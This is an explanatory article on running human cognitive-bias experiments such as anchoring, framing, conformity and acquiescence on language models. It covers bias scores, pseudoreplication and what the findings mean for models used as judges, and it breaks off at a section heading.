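# Human judgment-bias experiments on language models, and what they tell us about models used as judges

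## How bias is measured in people and in language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect it. Psychologists have documented many in people. People's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen (anchoring), and their choices change when the same facts are worded differently (framing). They also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content (acquiescence), to find an argument more logical when they already believe its conclusion (belief bias), and to move toward the answer a group has given (conformity).

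In recent years researchers have run the same experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know how closely models resemble people. Others have a more practical concern, because many language models are now used as judges. A developer gives the model a piece of work, often another model's answer, and asks the model to score it, compare it with other work or approve it. If a stray number or an impressive name in the request changes the score, the score partly reflects that detail instead of the quality of the work.

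### One difference, two groups

Nearly all of these experiments share one design. The experimenter writes two versions of a task, a control and a treatment, which are identical except that the treatment includes the feature suspected of causing bias. The experimenter then randomly assigns each person to one version, so the two groups should answer alike on average if the feature has no effect. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feature is responsible.

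The design detects inconsistency, so it can be used even when nobody knows the right answer, as with forecasts, tastes or the quality of an essay.

The best-known anchoring experiment used a wheel of fortune. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun the wheel in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The wheel looked random, but according to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, the experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

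An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The first few multiplications produce a larger number in the descending version, and the students adjusted too little from wherever they had got to. (The answer is 40,320.)

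The standard example of a framing experiment is a choice between two public health programmes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told 152 students that a disease would probably kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although 200 saved out of 600 is the same outcome as 400 dead. The wording changed the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points. Since neither wording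 is neutral, the experiment has two treatments and no control, so it can't show which wording caused the difference.

In the classic conformity study, *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine male college students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students were in on the experiment. On 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously gave the same wrong answer, and the remaining student answered after hearing most of them. Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, whereas people matching such lines without pressure err less than 1% of the time. Later accounts usually put the rate of conformity lower. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its famous findings, gives about 32% for the trials on which the majority was wrong, and points out that the other 68% of responses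 were independent.

Asch's subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but further opponents added little. A single truthful partner cut errors by about three quarters. The conformity effect has held up well in replications. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, which found an average error rate of 25%.

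Asch's experiment doesn't quite fit the phrase "irrelevant feature", because six other people's judgments are normally decent evidence about the length of a line. Asch avoided this problem by making the task so easy that nobody should need the evidence, but it returns in many later experiments, where a sensible respondent might use the feature that the experimenter regards as noise.

### The anchoring index

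A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups means little until one knows how far apart the anchors were. The anchoring index divides one by the other:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. Each extra point on the wheel raised the typical estimate by roughly a third of a point. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

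In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a calibration group, which estimates the quantities without seeing an anchor. They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This makes anchors comparable across questions and provides a baseline for checking whether the high anchor shifts estimates more than the low one, which one cannot tell from the published figures for the wheel. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average anchoring index of 0.49, as reported in *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment whose own average was 0.61. A likely reason for the higher figure, according to *Fooling with facts*, is that its anchors usually contained information about past values of what people had to predict.

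That explanation affects how to read any anchoring index, because people are right to move toward a useful number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore gives language models the same numbers under two descriptions, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. The high and low anchors are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. The study computes an index for each description, using logarithms to compare ratios instead of differences, and subtracts the random-number index from the reference index. A large positive result means that the model's estimates followed the credible source and mostly ignored the random one. A result near zero is ambiguous, because it could come from a model that ignores both numbers or one that fully adopts both.

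### The models under test

Developers build a language model in stages, and the stage matters for these experiments. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection, so it won't necessarily answer a question. In the next stage, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests and responses so that it follows instructions. Many developers then also train it on people's ratings of its answers. A reasoning model is trained to write out long working before it answers.

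A model judge is any language model asked to score, compare or approve a piece of work. In practice it is nearly always an instruction-tuned model or a reasoning model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses for such judges. Some public benchmarks use them to grade the models being compared. In preference learning, their verdicts on which answers are better become training material for another model. They also filter content, and in automated workflows they check drafts, which go back for revision until the judge approves them.

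In the last use, a small shift in score can have a large consequence. The judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested score answers from 0 to 5, and an answer needs a 4.0 to be accepted, so a drop from 4.1 to 3.9 sends the work back.

Their experiment is also a fair example of how the design used to measure bias in people is applied to language models. The judge grades the same answer under different prompts. The control prompt contains only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. One treatment adds a note that the answer is a revision. Another adds the note, an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. Because the score is random, it carries no information about the answer, but the prompt presents it as a real earlier evaluation and gives no indication that it is irrelevant.

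Models make some parts of the design easier. A person who has read both versions of the disease problem may notice that they are equivalent, which is one reason to use separate groups. A model keeps nothing between separate calls (unless the developer has switched on a memory feature), so a researcher can give both versions to the same model and use it as its own control. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) do this with Asch's experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They count conformity only when a model switches from the answer it gave alone to the specific wrong answer that the group endorses, which excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

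Isolating a single variable is harder with language models than with people, because changing one detail in a prompt may implicitly change others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment in which researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8 and asked whether a customer would buy it. The model answered as though competitors' prices and past prices had risen too, and simulated demand for the product at first rose with its price.

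Models can also be sensitive to small changes in a prompt that are irrelevant to the bias being tested. Lin cites work in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. A gap between control and treatment might therefore come from any change of text, and have nothing to do with anchoring or authority. Researchers can test for this by also varying irrelevant details, such as labels and the order of the options, and checking that the feature under test changes answers more than those details do. They need more than one wording of each prompt to do this.

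### The bias score

To compare many biases across many models, researchers need a common unit. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, define one for tasks with a fixed set of answers. In each task they name a target option, in most cases the one that people choose more often under the treatment. Then:

bias score = share of treatment prompts on which the model picks the target − share of control prompts on which it does

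If the model picks the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts, the score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

One of their tasks shows what a target is. The control offers two phones, one cheap and mediocre, the other expensive and good. The treatment adds a third phone, which is worse than one of the original two in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. Nobody should want the third phone, and adding it should not change the choice between the first two. But people choose the phone that is better than it in every respect more often when it is present, so that phone is the target.

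The same idea extends to answers on a numerical scale. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an anchoring example in which the control asks the model what level of resources it would allocate to some purpose, and the treatment first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The anchoring test comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which covers 30 biases with 200 scenarios each and five variations of each scenario, for 30,000 test cases in all. The score is the average treatment answer minus the average control answer, rescaled to fit between −1 and 1. It differs from the anchoring index because it compares an anchored answer with an unanchored one and does not divide by the distance between two anchors, so any table that includes both should explain the difference.

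When Itzhak and colleagues put their questions to base models, the models tended to produce more questions instead of answers. So the researchers listed the possible answers and took the one the model rated the most likely continuation. For the instruction-tuned models, they read the reply. Using two methods is common practice and probably unavoidable, but it means that a comparison between a base model and its tuned version also compares two ways of extracting an answer.

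A positive bias score means that the treatment moved the model in the direction in which it moves people. The size of the score, ignoring the sign, is how far a feature that should not matter moved the answer. Itzhak and colleagues tested models for the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour a sure prize over a gamble that is worth more on average. After instruction tuning, the model T5 scored 0.17 and the model OLMo scored −0.13. Only T5 resembles people here, but the two models are similarly reliable on this test, since the irrelevant feature moved both by a similar amount.

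For anyone who uses a model judge, the size of a bias usually matters more than its direction, because a judge that marks an essay down for having a professor's name on it is no better than one that marks it up.

A score can understate a bias in two ways. First, if the model already picks the target in 95% of control prompts, the score cannot exceed 0.05, however strong the bias. Second, opposite effects cancel when averaged. If a treatment raises the rate at which the model picks the target by 0.4 on half of the items and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest, the overall score is zero even though the treatment affects every item. An overall score of zero is reassuring only when the scores for individual items are also near zero.

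Psychologists often report a standardised effect, which is the shift divided by the spread of the answers, and this complicates comparisons of effect size between models and people. If a treatment moves scores by 0.3 points and human graders' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standardised effect is 0.3. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the same shift gives an effect of 1.0. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models often show larger effect sizes than people do, and significant effects where the original human studies found none. Some of this may be real susceptibility, but some is likely due to the smaller spread, because models' answers typically vary less than those of a human sample. The raw shift, in points or percentages, is safer to compare.

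### A thousand answers from one model

Asch tested 123 people. A researcher can get 123 answers from a model in a minute or so, but they all come from the same model, so the two samples are not equivalent.

Asch's 36.8% was an average over people who behaved very differently. About a quarter of his subjects never gave in to the majority, others went along nearly every time, and individuals were mostly consistent from trial to trial. The sample therefore supports a claim about roughly how often a population of similar students would yield in a similar setting. Suppose that a model, asked one question 123 times, also gives the majority's answer 37% of the time. All 123 answers come from the same system with the same training, so they differ only because the software picks words partly by chance, not because some respondents are more stubborn than others. With that randomness set to zero, the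 answers would be nearly identical.

Lin points out that separate calls with the same prompt can count as independent draws from one model's range of possible outputs, but not as independent participants. Treating them as participants inflates the sample size and produces confidence intervals that are too narrow, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. In a companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a person who reads 40 sentences in a reading experiment, which gives 40 observations from one reader.

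The design effect, a formula from survey research, shows how much information is lost when answers from the same respondent are correlated. *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to measure cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per respondent and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same respondent. For ten models with 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information about models in general as 20 independent ones would. The loss is usually smaller for a bias score, which is the difference between a model's treatment and control answers, because anything that raises both equally cancels out. Some loss remains because the size of the treatment's effect also varies between models.

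Repetition is still worth something. It pins down how one model responds to one item, and where a researcher has access to the model's internal probabilities even that is unnecessary. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which reruns the wheel experiment on language models with the original anchors of 10 and 65, reads off the probability that the model assigns to each candidate number and compares the whole distribution under the two anchors. (The 1974 result is so famous that models have surely met it in training, so the rerun is best seen as a check on the equipment.)

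Repeating the same items cannot show that a result holds for other items. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 evaluations, but these covered only 20 texts. They therefore averaged the repeated answers for each text and calculated margins of error by resampling the texts, which correctly treats the study as having 20 cases.

Telling a model to answer as different people doesn't help much either. According to *Representation Without Control* (2026), models' answers stay too alike across personas and understate the variety of a real human sample. The average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, because their errors are independent and cancel out. Lin mentions that simulated crowds of language models did not reproduce this effect, because their errors were not independent.

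A claim about language models in general requires testing many models, and most studies test few. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for the standard statistical corrections at about 50 clusters, which here means 50 models. With 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Models that share a developer or base model are also hardly independent of each other. For small panels of models, Lin advises treating the results as a description of the models tested and generalising, if at all, over a well-defined set of questions.

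## Classic psychology tasks given to language models

The earliest experiments of this kind tested a single model on a few famous problems from vignette studies, in which people read a short description of a hypothetical situation and answer a question about it. Vignettes are pure text, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. But the famous vignettes, their correct answers and the usual human mistakes have all appeared in print many times, so they may be in a model's training data.

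### GPT-3 and the textbook problems

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave twelve vignettes to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people commonly choose it, and so did GPT-3. Another vignette asks the likely colour of a taxi in an accident. People tend to ignore how common each colour of taxi is in the city, but GPT-3 took this into account and got roughly the right answer.

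GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly and made a common human mistake on the other six. Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like, but their definition covered correct answers as well as typical mistakes, so a flawless reasoner's answers would also all have been classed as human-like.

GPT-3 then made large errors when Binz and Schulz changed the vignettes slightly. In the taxi problem, 15% of the city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, yet GPT-3 put the chance that the cab was black at 20%. In another vignette, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 answered correctly when the cards came in that order but chose A and K when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K, whereas a model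 that understood the problem would give the same answer in either order.

Binz and Schulz also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's analysis of paired gambles, which had revealed six biases in people. GPT-3 showed only three of them: a framing effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, and a tendency to give the difference between 1% and 2% more weight than the difference between 41% and 42%. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) also found several effects from research on priming and number perception in GPT-3, but not anchoring.

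### Errors that appeared and then vanished

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three problems. However, three items are too few for useful statistics, and the problems were probably in GPT-3's training data.

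Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used 50 new versions of each problem. One version appears in the preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi's *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), and replaces the bat and ball with a food processor and a rice cooker. Together they cost $200, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. GPT-3 said that the rice cooker cost $160, when it costs $80. GPT-3 can't have copied $160 from the original problem, but the number is what you get by subtracting the $40 difference from the $200 total, which is the same mistake people make with the bat and ball.

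Hagendorff and colleagues gave the 150 problems to ten OpenAI models and compared their answers with those of 455 people. The table shows four of the models, listed from oldest to newest within each family.

| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
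| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smaller models mostly failed to understand the problems, and a model has to understand a problem to some extent before it can make the human-like error. Curie's correct answers seem to have been accidents, as it tended to repeat whatever number the prompt mentioned most. Models therefore began making the human-like error as they improved, and stopped as they improved further. A researcher who had tested only davinci-003 would have concluded that language models are even more prone to this error than people are.

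ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, but this only partly explains its accuracy. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to give only the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. Familiarity with the type of problem may also have contributed. On one type, davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% when it was given two solved examples. Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on these particular puzzles and suspected more general training in step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI had not published enough detail for them to check.

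The researchers found much the same pattern with 50 questions that contain a false assumption. One example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who took them. Davinci-003 accepted the false assumption 72% of the time, even though it stated the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly.

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that, on other puzzles, most of the models' wrong answers were not the mistakes that people make. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like biased answers, at 21.7%.

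### Batteries of biases

Later studies replaced the handful of puzzles with thousands of generated cases. The largest by number of biases is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which covers 30. The researchers chose the biases that management research discusses most from a published list of 188, skipping a few that they could not test on a language model or that duplicated others. Each of the 200 scenarios puts the model in the position of a manager, for example one deciding whether to proceed with a drug trial. GPT-4o filled in the details of each test. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

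The tests covered 20 models from eight developers. Most of the 30 average scores were positive (the human direction), with framing at 0.41 and anchoring at 0.39. Models differed widely, however. On anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05. Two biases were strongly reversed on average: status-quo bias, which is people's tendency to keep existing arrangements, and the disposition effect, which is their tendency to hold on to losing investments while selling winning ones.

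The study also ranks models by the average size of their scores, ignoring the sign. These averages range from 0.32 to 0.41. A simulated respondent that picks answers at random has an average score of about zero on every bias, but the average size of its scores is 0.54, higher than any real model's. The measure evidently counts random inconsistency as bias. It can also make a model that fails to answer look less biased. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was among the least biased on this measure, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of cases.

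Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested fewer biases on more models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios by hand for eight biases and filled each with 25 sets of names, objects and numbers. They wrote every question at five levels of detail. Forty-five models produced more than 2.8 million answers. The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

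Unlike bias scores, these percentages are not compared with a control. They are the share of answers that the researchers had classified in advance as biased, and some of those classifications are debatable. One example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and asks which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in dress trousers as biased, on the grounds that both are equally likely. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, and most people who had to bet would sensibly choose the person in dress trousers. Another example counts it as bias to prefer a guaranteed 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average, which many economists would call ordinary caution. Guessing also inflates the figures. If one of a question's three options is the biased answer, a model that guesses at random will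 be counted as biased a third of the time.

The comparisons within the study are more informative than the totals because they hold the questions constant. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, though the gains slowed above about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Knipper and colleagues report a figure of 39.5% for this effect, but they describe it as a share of cases in the abstract and as the largest reduction in the conclusion, so the trend is safer to quote. Models trained for explicit reasoning did better on framing than ordinary models of the same size, but not consistently on the other biases.

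More detailed prompts raised the average share of answers free of bias from 61.0% to 65.5%. The share rose most for availability (the tendency to judge an event likely because an example comes easily to mind), from 72.2% to 87.1%. But for overattribution (the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances), it fell from 66.7% with the shortest prompts to 52.3% at the third level of detail. The longer prompts may have drawn attention to the misleading cues.

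### Digital twins and the 54 countries

A stricter test compares models with the people they imitate, on the same items. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, did this with digital twins, which are models that receive a real person's earlier survey answers and then answer new questions as that person. The people in the dataset had already taken part in 16 bias experiments, so Zhang and Ma could check whether the twins showed the same effects as the people.

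None of the six models reproduced all 16. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced five, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b six each, two versions of DeepSeek V3 seven each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash eleven. The sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already paid for it, ran in the opposite direction in every model except V4-Flash. None of the three DeepSeek models showed a framing effect. In a vaccine scenario designed to reveal a preference for harm by inaction over harm by action, around 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Among the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a rate, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused. (Models have read a great deal of public health advice, so this item may measure their views on vaccination as much as anything else.)

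The twins matched people's real answers with 68% to 72% accuracy across 17 tasks, but that accuracy did not make them share people's biases. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* also cites more favourable replications of dozens of psychological experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. That literature covers much more than cognitive bias. A model can probably get many such results right by knowing how people tend to behave, but to reproduce a bias it has to make the mistake itself.

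The anchoring item shows a different problem. It was a version of the question about African countries that Tversky and Kahneman had used with their wheel of fortune, and the anchors made almost no difference to the models' answers. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number of countries, 54, in 99.95% of cases, Gemma-4-31B-it in 99.32% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.95%.

A person who knew the answer would also ignore the wheel. The item was designed for people who have to guess, so it cannot measure how a model guesses if the model already knows the answer. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had earlier found this problem in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, when they simulated a crowd of people estimating quantities. Some models gave more accurate answers than people would, which the researchers called hyper-accuracy distortion.

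### What new items protect against

Researchers usually write new items to reduce the risk of recall. *Anchors in the Machine* leaves the question about African countries out of its overall results. Its other questions ask about different groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, and some replace the anchors of 10 and 65 with other pairs that are also 55 points apart. The anchors still usually moved the six models' answers in the same direction as people's, though by very different amounts, so the effect does not depend on having memorised one famous experiment. But the replacement questions also have factual answers. They worked here partly because the models were small and old, and a newer model may be able to answer them correctly.

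Changing names and numbers protects well against a model recalling the exact text, but less well against one that has learned the general pattern. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of memorisation in a well-known knowledge test, rewording is enough to deal with verbatim recall, but detecting more diffuse memorisation takes new material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, understood how the tests are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

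Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, separated these possibilities more carefully than most. Bose ran each experiment in a textbook version and a version with invented content, using prompts that either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. On the disease problem, gpt-oss-120b almost always chose the certain option under both wordings when the prompt did not name the experiment, giving a framing effect of 0.02. When the prompt named it, the effect was 0.62, slightly above the human figure of about 0.50. With an invented, non-medical scenario, the effect was 0.79.

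If the model had been repeating the published percentages, the textbook version should have produced the larger effect. The result is more consistent with a model that knows what a framing experiment is supposed to show and behaves accordingly, and no amount of new content guards against that. (Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may not mean much. The difference between 0.02 and 0.62 is harder to dismiss.)

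New content can also change what an experiment measures. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of exactly zero. On questions about invented commodities, the index was 0.95, meaning the model more or less returned the anchor as its answer. The invented items ruled out recall, but they also left the model no basis for an answer except the anchor, which was the only number in the prompt. As Bose points out, using it may therefore have been rational rather than a sign of extreme bias.

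### Do models share human biases?

These results do not support the general claim that language models share human biases. The framing effect averaged 0.41 across 20 models in the management scenarios, but it was absent from three DeepSeek models acting as digital twins, and gpt-oss-120b showed it only when the prompt named the experiment. The same model can also give different results in different studies. Bose found essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b under any condition, while Zhang and Ma found a reversed one, perhaps partly because Bose's prompts stated outright that continuing had poor prospects. Results also vary by language. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian, and found confirmation bias only in ChatGPT and only in Russian.

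Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and more advanced models became more human-like on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. This pattern fits the reflection problems, where a model can work out the correct answer, and the African question, where it can remember it. It fits less well with the missing sunk-cost effects and the reversed status-quo bias, which both concern preferences. The pattern is therefore useful for making a first guess about an untested bias, but probably not for much more.

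Agreement in direction is also a low bar. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, score agreement about whether an effect exists separately from agreement about its size. In its simplest form the first score is

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p is the probability that the effect exists in people, given the human data, and q is the same probability for the model. If the human evidence is evenly balanced, p is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 whatever the model does, so an inconclusive human study can neither help nor hurt it. A model with a framing effect ten times too large can do well on this score and badly on the score for size. Across 12 classic studies and ten models, Liu and colleagues found limited and inconsistent agreement with people on whether effects exist, and larger models were not reliably better. That does not contradict the finding that larger models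 give fewer biased answers, because a model can depart from human behaviour by being less biased.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a memory task, the models, like people, responded more often to misleading items than to control items. But they also raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that should not have fooled anyone.

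All of these comparisons begin with a list of human biases. They can show which of those biases a model has, but they are poorly suited to finding biases that people do not have, such as the sensitivity to option labels that Lin describes. A model that showed none of the listed biases could still be an unreliable judge.

### From vignettes to grading

A well-designed vignette experiment shows that a particular change to a prompt alters a particular model's answers, but grading is a very different task. In the vignette, the model is told to imagine being a manager and choose a percentage, with no further material to consult. A model judge has a real piece of work to assess, usually with a set of criteria, and its likely sources of bias include an earlier score and the author's name. The 30-bias benchmark comes with its creators' warning that no benchmark removes the need to test a model in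 its intended use. In the results from Bose, a single phrase identifying the experiment turned a negligible framing effect into a large one. Grading prompts do not normally mention psychology experiments, so results from prompts that do are a poor guide to a judge's behaviour.

In Bose's anchoring tests, the same model ignored the anchor completely when it knew the answer (an index of 0) and adopted it almost completely when it knew nothing (0.95). A model judge is normally between these two cases, because it has no stored score for the essay it is grading but has a good deal of evidence in the essay itself. People with partial knowledge rely partly on the anchor. Bose did not test questions on which the model had partial knowledge, so a judge's index could fall almost anywhere between the two results.

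## Survey experiments: saying yes, saying no and the wording of the judge's question

Many model judges answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this answer correct?" Survey researchers distrust such questions because of acquiescence, people's tendency to agree regardless of content. According to Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the survey researcher Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10%. One proposed cause is that respondents see whoever wrote the questionnaire as an authority and think it polite not to disagree. Survey designers therefore prefer questions that name both options ("Is the weather good or bad?") to those that name only one ("Is the weather good?").

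### The first tests on models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five biases known from survey research, including acquiescence. They rewrote questions from a large American opinion survey. In one control question, they asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. In the treatment version, they used the words "Wouldn't you agree" to ask whether it was more united.

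No model showed the human pattern on all five biases. Some of the 2,578 question pairs differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters. These don't change people's answers, but every model changed its answers significantly on some of them. The models were Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 variants, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Only 176 of the pairs concerned acquiescence, which Braun thought too few. Braun also objected to "wouldn't you agree", because "yes" and "no" are both ambiguous replies to a negative question. The follow-up used 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish, all about legal texts. One neutral question, for example, was whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions of it were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

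In English, all five models chose an option less often when choosing it meant answering "yes". GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 when the question named both options, but said "yes" only 1,249 times when the question named only the first. Braun concluded that models lean toward the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

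The first half of that conclusion follows from the counts, but the second half, that models also say "no" too often when asked whether they disagree, is doubtful. Braun compared those "no" answers with the model's "void" answers in the neutral version. The right comparison is with "valid", because someone who does not disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, which is more than the 1,265 times it chose "void" but far fewer than the 2,129 times it chose "valid".

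### The two-wording check

There is a way to measure a lean toward "yes" or "no" without a neutral question. Ask the judge about every item twice, in separate calls, once whether the answer is correct and once whether it is incorrect. Suppose that the judge says "yes" regardless of the question with probability a, says "no" regardless with probability b, and otherwise gives its real opinion. If its real opinion is that a share q of the answers are correct, then:

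"yes" rate for "Is this answer correct?" = a + (1 − a − b) × q

"yes" rate for "Is this answer incorrect?" = a + (1 − a − b) × (1 − q)

The two rates add up to 1 + a − b. The judge's opinion cancels out, so the check doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. If a judge answers "yes" to 73% of the first questions and 37% of the second, the sum is 1.10 and the net yes-bias, a − b, is 0.10.

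The check gives only the difference between a and b. Rates of 0.73 and 0.37 could come from a judge that says "yes" regardless of the question 10% of the time and never says "no" regardless of the question. They could also come from a judge that says "yes" regardless 30% of the time and "no" regardless 20% of the time, so it ignores the question half the time. To tell these judges apart, a researcher also has to count how often the judge gives the same answer to both questions about an item.

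The check also assumes that the two questions are exact opposites, but a judge could reasonably say "no" to both if an answer is half right.

Braun did not add up the two rates, but the published counts allow us to do so. In English, GPT-4o said "yes" to 42% of the "do you agree" questions and 57% of the "do you disagree" questions, which gives a net bias of −0.02. The other four models lean toward "yes", with net biases between +0.20 and +0.30. Some of this lean may come from trouble with the word "disagree" rather than a tendency to say "yes". Still, the lean toward "no" in Braun's study depends on the neutral question chosen as the baseline, and is weak evidence that models in general tend to say "no".

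Later work suggests that there is no general direction. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short logic questions. In one, someone must be at a party, and the model has to say whether it is true that they will probably be there. The matching question asks whether it is false. Their bias measure works out as the average of two two-wording checks, one on valid inferences and one on invalid ones. It ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25, so even two models from the same developer can lean in opposite directions. (The researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off wherever they could, so these are the models' immediate answers.)

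Overall accuracy can hide a large bias. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything and still got 54.8% of the questions right.

### Judges asked both ways

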